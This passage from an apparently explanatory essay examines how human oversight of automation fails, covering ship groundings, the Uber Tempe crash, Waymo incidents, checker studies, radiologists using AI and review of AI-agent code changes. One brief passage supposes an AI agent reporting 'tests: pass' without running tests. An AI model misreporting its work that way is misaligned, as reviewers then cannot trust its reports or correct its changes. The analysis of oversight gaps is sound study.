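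Even an outside warning would have been easy to dismiss. At about 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship, intending to tell its crew that large cruise ships seldom went into that area. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer, if he heard the call, did not respond, because the boat gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was and nothing in the call sounded urgent.

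The master, whose job was to supervise the officers, phoned the bridge three times and visited it three times between 16:45 and 22:00 that day. On his visits he looked at the positions on the paper chart and at the ship's symbol on the radar map. Both came from the GPS receiver, so they agreed with each other and with the planned route. He left the bridge satisfied at about 22:10. Ten minutes later the ship swerved. He ran back up, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The ship grounded at 22:25, before the helmsman could carry out the master's order to turn.

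The NTSB said the probable causes were the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator training, but the cruise line had not bought any, and no international rule required it to. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job.

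The second officer was only partly responsible. He lied to the master, and an honest answer about the second buoy might well have saved the ship. But by the time he took over for the last watch, the false position had been on the receiver for 31 hours, and his two colleagues and the master had accepted it too.

### Mode confusion on the Manawanui

The officers of the Royal Majesty thought their receiver was in one mode when it was in another, an error known as mode confusion. The NTSB gives another example, an Airbus A320 that hit a mountainside near Strasbourg in January 1992. According to the French investigation, the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the cockpit displays for the two modes looked almost identical.

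In October 2024 New Zealand's navy lost a ship, HMNZS Manawanui, through a similar confusion. The ship was surveying a reef off Samoa with 75 people on board. According to the shipping publication DCN, it was about half a nautical mile from the reef and heading towards it at 6 knots when the crew prepared to turn. They tried to steer with the thruster controls, which had no effect because the autopilot was still on, according to gCaptain's *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion*. The New Zealand Defence Force published the inquiry's first findings in *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), in which the head of the navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, attributed the grounding to a series of human errors.

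Unlike the crew of the Royal Majesty, this crew noticed at once that something was wrong, but they wrongly thought the thruster controls had failed. According to the broadcaster DW, they did not check whether the ship was under manual control. At 6 knots a ship covers half a mile in five minutes, and this one was speeding up. It hit the reef at 11 knots and travelled another 365 metres. The NZ Herald reports that the crew took ten minutes to regain full control of the propulsion by disengaging the autopilot. They all had to abandon the ship, and it sank the next day.

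The inquiry's final report, published six months after the loss, found twelve contributing factors besides the direct causes, according to NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025). gCaptain links the loss to deficiencies in training.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 21:58 on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. It drove itself on mapped routes while an employee in the driver's seat, the operator, was supposed to watch the road and the system. The table, drawn from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows what the system recorded alongside what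 the operator was doing.

| Seconds before impact | System's classification of the pedestrian | Path the system predicted | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | Looking down |
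| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Turns the steering wheel |

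The car's sensors first detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away and tracked her until the crash, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It based its predictions on an object's type and previous positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. It also assumed that objects of unknown type were stationary. As a result, although the woman was walking steadily across the road, the software repeatedly predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

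The software also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times by then.

When the system finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited for one second instead of braking hard. Uber had programmed this delay because false alarms would otherwise have caused violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. After the delay, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman, when the operator had already been looking at the road for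 most of a second.

Removing the one-second wait would not have prevented the collision, because the system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to that gradually. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within those limits would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the quicker build-up that Uber permitted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

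The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the collision or made it less severe, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

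### One operator, seldom checked

With the emergency braking off and Uber's own braking restricted, the operator was the main safeguard. Uber's procedures required her to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She had completed a three-week training course and driven this route 73 times in self-driving mode. She had no reprimands and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

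On the night of the crash she was streaming a television show on her phone, which company rules prohibited. The in-car camera showed that she was looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction.

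The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The street lighting was adequate and nothing blocked the view. But the NTSB also wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and cited experiments in which people missed more failures when they were rare. An operator who obeyed the phone rule would have been much safer, but Uber could not assume that even she would stay alert on the seventy-fourth trip.

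Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the recording simpler, and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told investigators that this change let it put more test cars on the road. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. She also had no colleague beside her who might have seen the pedestrian or objected to her using the phone.

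The camera that recorded the operator's gaze could have partly replaced that colleague. Uber said managers checked recordings at random but could not document how often. It acknowledged that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and her supervisor did not mention having watched any.

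Uber had reason to check its operators more often. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its few checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and there were probably others. It retrained nine of the 18 and dismissed the other nine. Regular checks would not have taken long. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, so each supervisor would have needed less than three hours a week to watch ten minutes of video from each of their operators. If this operator's earlier trips were anything like her last one, ten minutes of video would have been enough to catch her breaking the rule.

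It was also unclear who at Uber should have noticed that nobody was checking. The group had no safety division or safety plan. Its head of operations also carried out a safety manager's duties, despite having no background in safety management. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a statement attached to its report that management had also become complacent, and that Uber had dropped the second operator partly because the tests were going so well.

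Arizona was not checking Uber's tests either. It did not require companies to apply for permission to test, and Uber never submitted a safety plan to it. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies to declare that their vehicles met some basic conditions, but only if they tested with nobody inside, and the state had no process for verifying those declarations. A car with an operator only had to meet the rules for ordinary traffic. Arizona, like Uber, was therefore relying on the operator, and it knew even less than Uber about what she was doing.

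The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to submit safety assessments of their own systems, but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16 assessments, while California, which required permits, had issued them to 62 developers.

### Causes, changes and the criminal case

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed three contributing factors that resulted from Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

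In the Royal Majesty case, by contrast, the board included the company's training and the system's design in the probable cause. The Tempe operator had broken an explicit rule, which may explain why the board put her first. But the facts about Uber would have justified similar treatment. A company that knows its operators use their phones, and has cameras that can show them doing it, has about as much control over the danger as the operators do.

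The board does not assign legal fault, and federal law prevents parties in a suit for damages from using its reports as evidence. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

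Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It went back to putting two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, whereas the earlier recordings had been useful only if a manager chose to open them.

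Uber also changed the software so that it kept an object's previous positions when the classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked without the one-second wait. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided the collision. Uber had already studied the accident, so a good result was likely, but most of the changes corrected faults that the investigation had documented.

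The regulators moved more slowly. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the safety assessments and evaluate them, and that Arizona review each company's plan for inattentive operators before allowing tests, but it could not order either to comply. In letters sent in December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked them to reply within 90 days. At that point other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

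### Different failures of watching

Better attention would probably have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, but it might not have saved the Royal Majesty. An officer who watched the radar map continuously for four hours would have seen the ship appear exactly on course. The officers needed to check a second source of position even when they had no reason to doubt the first, or to read the small letters that showed which mode the receiver was in. In Tempe, the operator had no such display and had to watch the road herself, because the system gave her no useful warning.

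The master of the Royal Majesty checked often, but he used the same bad data as his officers. Uber's managers had good independent evidence of what their operators were doing but seldom looked at it. A hospital committee overseeing a sepsis model can make either mistake, by relying only on a dashboard fed by the same faulty data as the model or by never looking at its own outcome figures.

The time available also affects what a supervisor can do. The master had a day and a half to check the Loran-C, and a single look could have put the ship back on course. In Tempe, no manager could have stepped in during the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact. Managers there needed to find out beforehand, over weeks of ordinary trips, that an operator had stopped watching.

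### Driverless taxis and remote staff

Driverless taxis have no operator on board who could become distracted. Waymo, the largest US service, has remote staff who advise its cars, mostly when a car sends a request for help. They don't watch each trip continuously, and the software continues to control the car. This solves part of the problem in Tempe, because somebody has the job of answering each request. However, it depends on the software detecting when it needs help and enough staff being free to respond.

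On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed thousands of them that day, but that they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. So many cars asked at once that requests backed up, and the delays added to the congestion. A company with enough remote staff to handle scattered requests may have far too few when one event affects the whole fleet.

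Investigations into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses raise the question of who notices when a self-driving car makes a mistake. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out and its red lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around such a bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, including several times after the company had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a software recall in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

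The district found the Austin cases through the bus cameras it uses to catch drivers who don't stop. Waymo's cars record far more than those cameras do, but the district counted the violations and told the company that its update had not worked. It could do this because it had its own evidence and a reason to check it every day.

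## Why a second checker can catch less than expected

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate plants because they consider human operators unreliable, yet leave those operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. One of these tasks is watching the automation for failures.

Experiments have found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The officers of the Royal Majesty apparently did something similar when they copied positions every hour from a screen without noticing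 the warning it also displayed.

Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in asking people to check a computer that was installed because it makes certain decisions better and faster than they do. The operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to check them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who has to take over may no longer know how, and the supervisor they call may not know either.

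People can do some checks without help, such as finding a crack in a circuit board or a tumour on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Many later experiments use tasks like these, so if people miss more with a machine's help than alone, lack of ability can't be the reason.

### Attention, effort and the feeling of control

Automation complacency means watching a usually reliable system less closely than the task requires. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant for one group and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the other. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability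 group was catching substantially fewer of the routine's failures than the other group.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also links complacency to doing several tasks at once, when manual work competes for attention. This differs from the boredom that worried Bainbridge. A nurse with eleven other patients is rarely bored, but she has good reason to look away from a score that is usually right.

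Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they are in a group. Loafing concerns motivation more than attention, and it can happen without any machine. According to Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner performs well, and when their own work duplicates the partner's. All three conditions often hold for someone who rechecks a reliable machine's output. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, pairs of people checked the automated decisions in a chemical plant. Each person checked so few that the two together did not check significantly more decisions than one person working alone.

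People may also watch less well because they don't feel in control. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, measured this feeling with a known illusion in which the gap between a voluntary action and its effect seems shorter than it is. A longer estimate of the gap suggests a weaker sense of control. Thirteen people, none of them expert pilots, supervised a simulated aircraft and steered it away from other traffic. With the least automation, they chose a new heading, set it and pressed a button to carry it out. As automation increased, software took over first the choice, then the setting, and finally the button press.

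At each step the estimates grew longer, and people gave themselves less credit for avoiding the other aircraft. Their feeling of control was already weakening while they still pressed the button. Someone who approves an AI system's recommendations is in roughly the same position. The illusion did not vary significantly with automation at the experiment's shortest delay, three quarters of a second, so the measure has limits.

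*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports a different result from a task in which people followed a moving target with a joystick while software helped them. Their sense of control rose with the amount of help and fell only once automation exceeded 90%. They kept steering throughout, which may be why they felt the success was their own.

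Neither experiment tested whether people who feel less in control also miss more failures. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of the situation. Their sense of control did not significantly influence whether they intended to take over in an emergency. A weaker sense of control is therefore the least well supported of these explanations for missed failures, although it may still affect how people feel about a job that consists of approving things.

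### The robot that missed five defects

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Twenty-two worked alone. The other 20 believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw its red marks around the defects. They had to find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. In fact, the robot only moved a webcam over trays of boards behind a partition, and the researchers had decided in advance which defects to mark.

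The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that the participant moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each picture they uncovered and how long they took. Each of the four blocks had 80 pictures and 24 defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks but only 19 in the last. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects the robot missed, while people following the robot found 3.3.

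This difference didn't show up in the records of their searches. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each picture, and both sped up from about 19 seconds a picture to about 11. The formal comparisons of effort left out the last block, where the misses occurred, but the averages there were similar too. In questionnaires, both groups said they had felt responsible for the task and had tried hard, with no significant difference between them. A factory manager who saw these records and answers would have had no reason to think that one group was checking less well.

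Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people who checked after the robot still searched but took in less of what they saw. They compare this with a study in which most airline pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

It is hard to say whether this was complacency or loafing, because the robot was both a reliable machine and a partner in a shared task. Showing another group the same marks and telling them that a human colleague had made them would help separate the two. It could also have been neither, because people miss more when targets are rare, as the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), and a very good first checker leaves few new defects for the next one to find. For the first 240 pictures, the people following the robot had nothing new to find, whereas those working alone found a defect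 in roughly every fourth picture.

The experiment was small, and its main result depends on five defects. The reported 0.029 probability of a difference this large arising by chance matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences where the robot group did worse. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The participants were students aged 22 to 30 who did the task once, for about 90 minutes. Professional inspectors might do better, or might do worse after months without a robot mistake.

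### Why solo error rates don't simply multiply

The robot missed 5 of 96 defects, or 5.2%. If the people checking after it had missed 16% of those, the same rate as people working alone, 0.8% of all defects would have escaped both checks. They missed 34%, which raises the share to 1.8%.

| Arrangement | Share of the robot's misses that the person also misses | Defects that escape, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
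| Robot alone | – | 521 |
| Robot, then a person as careful as those working alone | 16% | 83 |
| Robot, then a person who performs as observed | 34% | 177 |

A factory that estimated the value of the second check from solo tests would expect about half as many defects to reach customers as actually would. The second check was still worth having, because only a third as many defects escaped as with the robot alone. Provided that people left the robot's correct marks in place, the pair also did much better than people working alone, who missed about 20% of all the defects in the experiment.

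The share of faults that both checkers miss is the first checker's miss rate multiplied by the rate at which the second misses *what the first one missed*. Using the second checker's solo miss rate is only right if the two are independent. Cymek gives the standard example, in which one person finds 70% of faulty components, so two independent people should find 91% and three should find 97.3%.

Two checkers' misses may not be independent. People may check differently when they know about the other check, as in the robot experiment, and some defects are difficult for everyone. Suppose half of all defects are easy, so that each checker misses 2% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 30%. Each checker alone then misses 16% of all defects, and if their misses were independent, both would miss 2.6%. But both miss 0.04% of the easy defects and 9% of the hard ones, an average of 4.5%,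 which is nearly twice the estimate even though neither checker has become less careful.

In general, if *p* and *q* are the chances that the first and second checker miss a particular defect, the share that both miss is

mean(*pq*) = mean(*p*) × mean(*q*) + cov(*p*, *q*).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the same defects tend to be hard for both checkers. In the robot experiment, the researchers chose which defects the robot would miss, and both groups faced the same five, so shared difficulty can't explain the difference between the groups. A real inspection robot would probably miss the finest cracks, which people may also find hard to see, and then more than 1.8% could escape. The covariance can also be negative, if the machine tends to miss defects that people find easy. Two checks can then be safer than the multiplication suggests, which is a good reason to pair checkers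 with different weaknesses.

### Checking after another person

In the 2024 study, Cymek ran two experiments with people as partners. The participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise and rotated at various angles, while ignoring any Fs. Only one image in ten contained a target, and Cymek used a coloured frame to press people to hurry. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

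In the blinded experiment, inspectors could not see their partner's marks, and Cymek found no sign of loafing. People in pairs searched as much of each image as people working alone and spent as long on it. Individually, they also found slightly more targets, though that difference could be chance. Together, a pair found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person working alone. Multiplying the miss rates of two people working alone predicts that a pair would find 64%. The pairs did better than this because their individual detection rates were higher. Multiplying their own miss rates predicts 73%, very close to what they achieved.

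In the nonblinded experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they thought came from their partner. The marks were correct for three blocks but missing from the last, which contained nine targets. Cymek had expected the second inspectors to loaf, but they found 3.1 of the nine on average, not significantly fewer than the 3.2 found by people working alone. The second inspectors spent less time on each image than the first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6). They also raised fewer false alarms than either group.

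This null result weakens the case that a reliable partner always makes people careless, but it doesn't refute the robot result. A partner who marks nothing in 80 images arouses more suspicion than one who marks 19 of 24 defects, and the second inspectors searched slightly more of each image in the last block. With about 19 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

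Pairs again found far more than people working alone, 67% against 36% in the last block. Some of that advantage may come from the extra time, since two people together spent about twice as long on each image as one. Neither experiment tested one inspector working for twice as long. The second inspectors also never saw their partners' real marks, so the combined score doesn't show how a nonblinded pair would perform.

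Loafing did appear in an earlier nonblinded experiment by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who followed a highly reliable partner checked much less. A study of document checking found the same effect, but only when the first checker was reliable. A large drop in checking may require both competing tasks and a good partner, and many workplaces have both. In interviews, hospital staff who double-check drug doses have described feeling less responsible, skipping the check when rushed and deferring to senior colleagues.

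### Radiologists reading with AI

Professionals can lose far more than one defect in five. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of ten mammogram readers, published in July 2026 by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. The readers judged 60 cases without help and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

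The readers' eyes moved almost as before. On these cases they fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The AuntMinnieEurope commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* attributes the missed cancers to a narrower visual search. But reductions of 4% to 6% seem too small to explain why detection nearly halved. The readers may have looked at the cancers but taken in less, like the students following the robot, or noticed something and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

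Experience only partly protects a checker from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. These differences include both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. Also, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, which is probably a much higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate.

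Radiologists do sometimes overrule machines, however. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The radiologists saw the marks of a first reader, which was either an AI or another radiologist. Adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI, mainly because the second readers rejected its false alarms. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a human or an AI (19% against 14%).

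The second readers were much worse at finding cancers that the first reader had missed. Across AI and human first readers combined, they missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (62%), but only 13 of the 316 that the first reader had marked (4%). The first readers had missed 14% of the cancers, and radiologists reading first, without any marks to guide them, missed about 16%. If the two readers' misses were independent, multiplying these rates would give 2.2% of cancers missed by both. The actual figure was 8.7%, about four times as high. Part of the difference must come from cancers that were hard for both readers to see, and part from the first reader's influence on the second, but the study can't separate the two.

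The second reader's decision was also final, so those 13 cancers counted as missed even though the first reader had marked them. Second readers caught 20 cancers that first readers had missed, so the net gain was seven in 368 readings of a breast with cancer. In Cymek's experiments, by contrast, a target counted as found if either inspector marked it. That rule keeps every correct detection but also every false alarm, which in breast screening means calling a healthy woman back for more tests.

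Radiologists seem to overestimate how independent an AI's opinion is. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight but also treated them as statistically independent of their own information. When a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests.

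Other studies have found that AI helps. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports a 2025 experiment in which 12 radiologists distinguished cancer from healthy tissue more accurately with AI support than without it. They spent more time on the areas the AI marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. A week after Chen's study appeared, the same journal published another in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists.

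These results can all be true, because the overall effect depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Suppose it misses 10% of them, and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, as in Chen's study. That lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. If the AI's marks help readers catch an extra 5% of the other cancers, that adds 4.5 points, for a net gain of 1.3 points. Someone looking only at the hospital's overall detection rate would see it rise, but would not learn that readers had become much worse at finding the cancers the AI misses.

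## When there are more decisions than people can check

The inspectors and radiologists in those experiments could look at every case, but a person who approves the work of AI systems may not have time to. The best evidence comes from software development, because AI agents now write a large share of software and programmers' tools record who approved each change.

In the usual workflow, a programmer gives an agent a task, such as fixing a bug. The agent edits the code and submits a pull request, a proposal to merge its edits into the main program. A server then runs automated tests, a practice called continuous integration. If the tests pass, a human reviewer reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections.

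The tests cover only what someone thought to specify. They can show that the program still builds and passes them. The reviewer is supposed to judge whether the tests are sufficient and whether the change does what the team wanted, because the tests can't show either.

### Authority without capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that reviewers can keep the power to approve changes after losing the ability to understand them. In their terms, a person has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to put it into effect and the organisation recognises them as the decision-maker, whether or not they understand it. A person has capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what the decision is based on, what it changes and how it could fail, well enough to answer for it. Even an expert lacks capacity without enough time, attention and access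 to the code.

A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both. For a decision *D* and any person or other entity *E*:

Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) and, for every *E*, not [Authority(*E*, *D*) and Capacity(*E*, *D*)].

Owens and colleagues had already used the term for hospital work that nobody sees as their job. Here, someone is assigned the work and is recorded as having done it.

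Romanchuk and Bondar call approval without understanding "ritual review". It leaves the same record as a careful review, so an investigator can't tell the two apart afterwards. Everyone has followed the procedure, but nobody both understood the change and approved it. The reviewer points to the test results, which may rest on the agent's own report. In one of Romanchuk and Bondar's illustrations, a program accepts the words "tests: pass" in that report as proof that the tests ran, though an agent could write those words without running anything.

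### Twelve changes or sixty

Romanchuk and Bondar compare *G*, the number of decisions that need approval each day, with *H*, the number that one person can understand and check in a day. While *G* is no larger than *H*, the reviewer can answer for every approval. They claim that once *G*/*H* passes a threshold, τ, the reviewer has too little time to understand each decision, and checking stops influencing the outcome. Companies can raise *G* by running more agents in parallel, but total checking capacity grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers.

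Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to check a change properly and has six hours a day, so *H* is 12. If agents submit 60 changes a day, the reviewer can check 12 properly and approve 48 unread, or spend six minutes on each of the 60. If understanding a typical change takes at least ten minutes, the threshold is 36 changes a day (τ = 3), so a reviewer who divides the time evenly among 60 understands none of them.

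Reading 12 of the 60 changes properly leaves a responsibility vacuum for the other 48. Skimming leaves one for all 60, but it might still catch more faults. Suppose a proper check finds 80% of serious faults. Checking 12 changes at random then finds 16% of the faults on average, so skimming does better if a six-minute look finds more than 16%. The method that catches the most faults may therefore leave nobody able to answer for any particular change. The reviewer could avoid this conflict by picking out the risky changes. If the 12 riskiest contained half of the faults, checking them properly would find 40% of all faults.

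Romanchuk and Bondar don't measure the threshold, and they say they don't need to, because for any fixed *H* some value of *G* is too high. That is true, but it doesn't show that any company has reached that point. Their claim that checking collapses suddenly is also doubtful. A corrected label takes a minute to review, while a change to a payment system might take a day. As the queue grows, the reviewer would probably first lose the ability to check the difficult changes, and the decline would look gradual.

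The argument also assumes that somebody must approve each change individually and that nobody is responsible for a whole batch. Over a five-day week, the reviewer in the example could instead properly check a random sample of 60 of the 300 changes. If none of the 60 had a detectable fault, the reviewer could be about 95% confident that at most 5% of the week's changes had one. A person could reasonably take responsibility for the week's output on that basis, though not for a particular change they never read.

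Romanchuk and Bondar consider responsibility for batches an acceptable solution. Their alternatives are to slow the agents to the reviewers' pace, or to let the system deploy changes itself and hold the organisation liable.

### Whether more tests help

After a failure, managers often ask for more automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can widen the gap between what reviewers approve and what they understand. A reviewer can see in a second that the tests passed, but reading the code takes half an hour. The more test results there are, the easier it is for a hurried reviewer to rely on them. Teams then lose the habit of reading the code, which lowers *H* further.

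Even if this is right, the software can become safer. In the example with 60 changes, a reviewer who checks 12 at random lets 84% of the faults through. If new tests catch a quarter of all faults and the reviewer then stops reading code, 75% get through, so users are better off although nobody understands any of the changes. With only 12 changes a day, the reviewer can read everything and lets 20% through. New tests would then have to catch 80% of the faults to make up for the lost reading. Extra tests are therefore most likely to do harm where people still review properly.

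Older research gives mixed evidence on whether automated tests lead reviewers to read less code. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (Rahman and Roy, 2018) examined 578,000 automated builds and found that a successful build made new review activity more likely. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) describes a study of 685 projects in which continuous integration saved about one review comment per pull request. Reviewers may have read less, or the tests may have already caught what they would have pointed out. Some developers quoted in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) said that automation let them concentrate on logic, security and design. These studies mostly concern code written at a human pace, so they provide little evidence about reviewers with five times more work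 than they can do.

The tests also need checking. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) warns that faulty tests can hide defects and give false confidence. It also found that reviewers of test code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, focused more on superficial improvements and less on defects than reviewers in an earlier study of Gerrit, another code-review platform. If an agent misunderstands a task and then writes the tests for its own code, the code and the tests may contain the same mistake, and the tests will pass.

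### What happened to review at one company

The best field data come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to handle.

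People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%.

| Kind of review | Before, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, per 310 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

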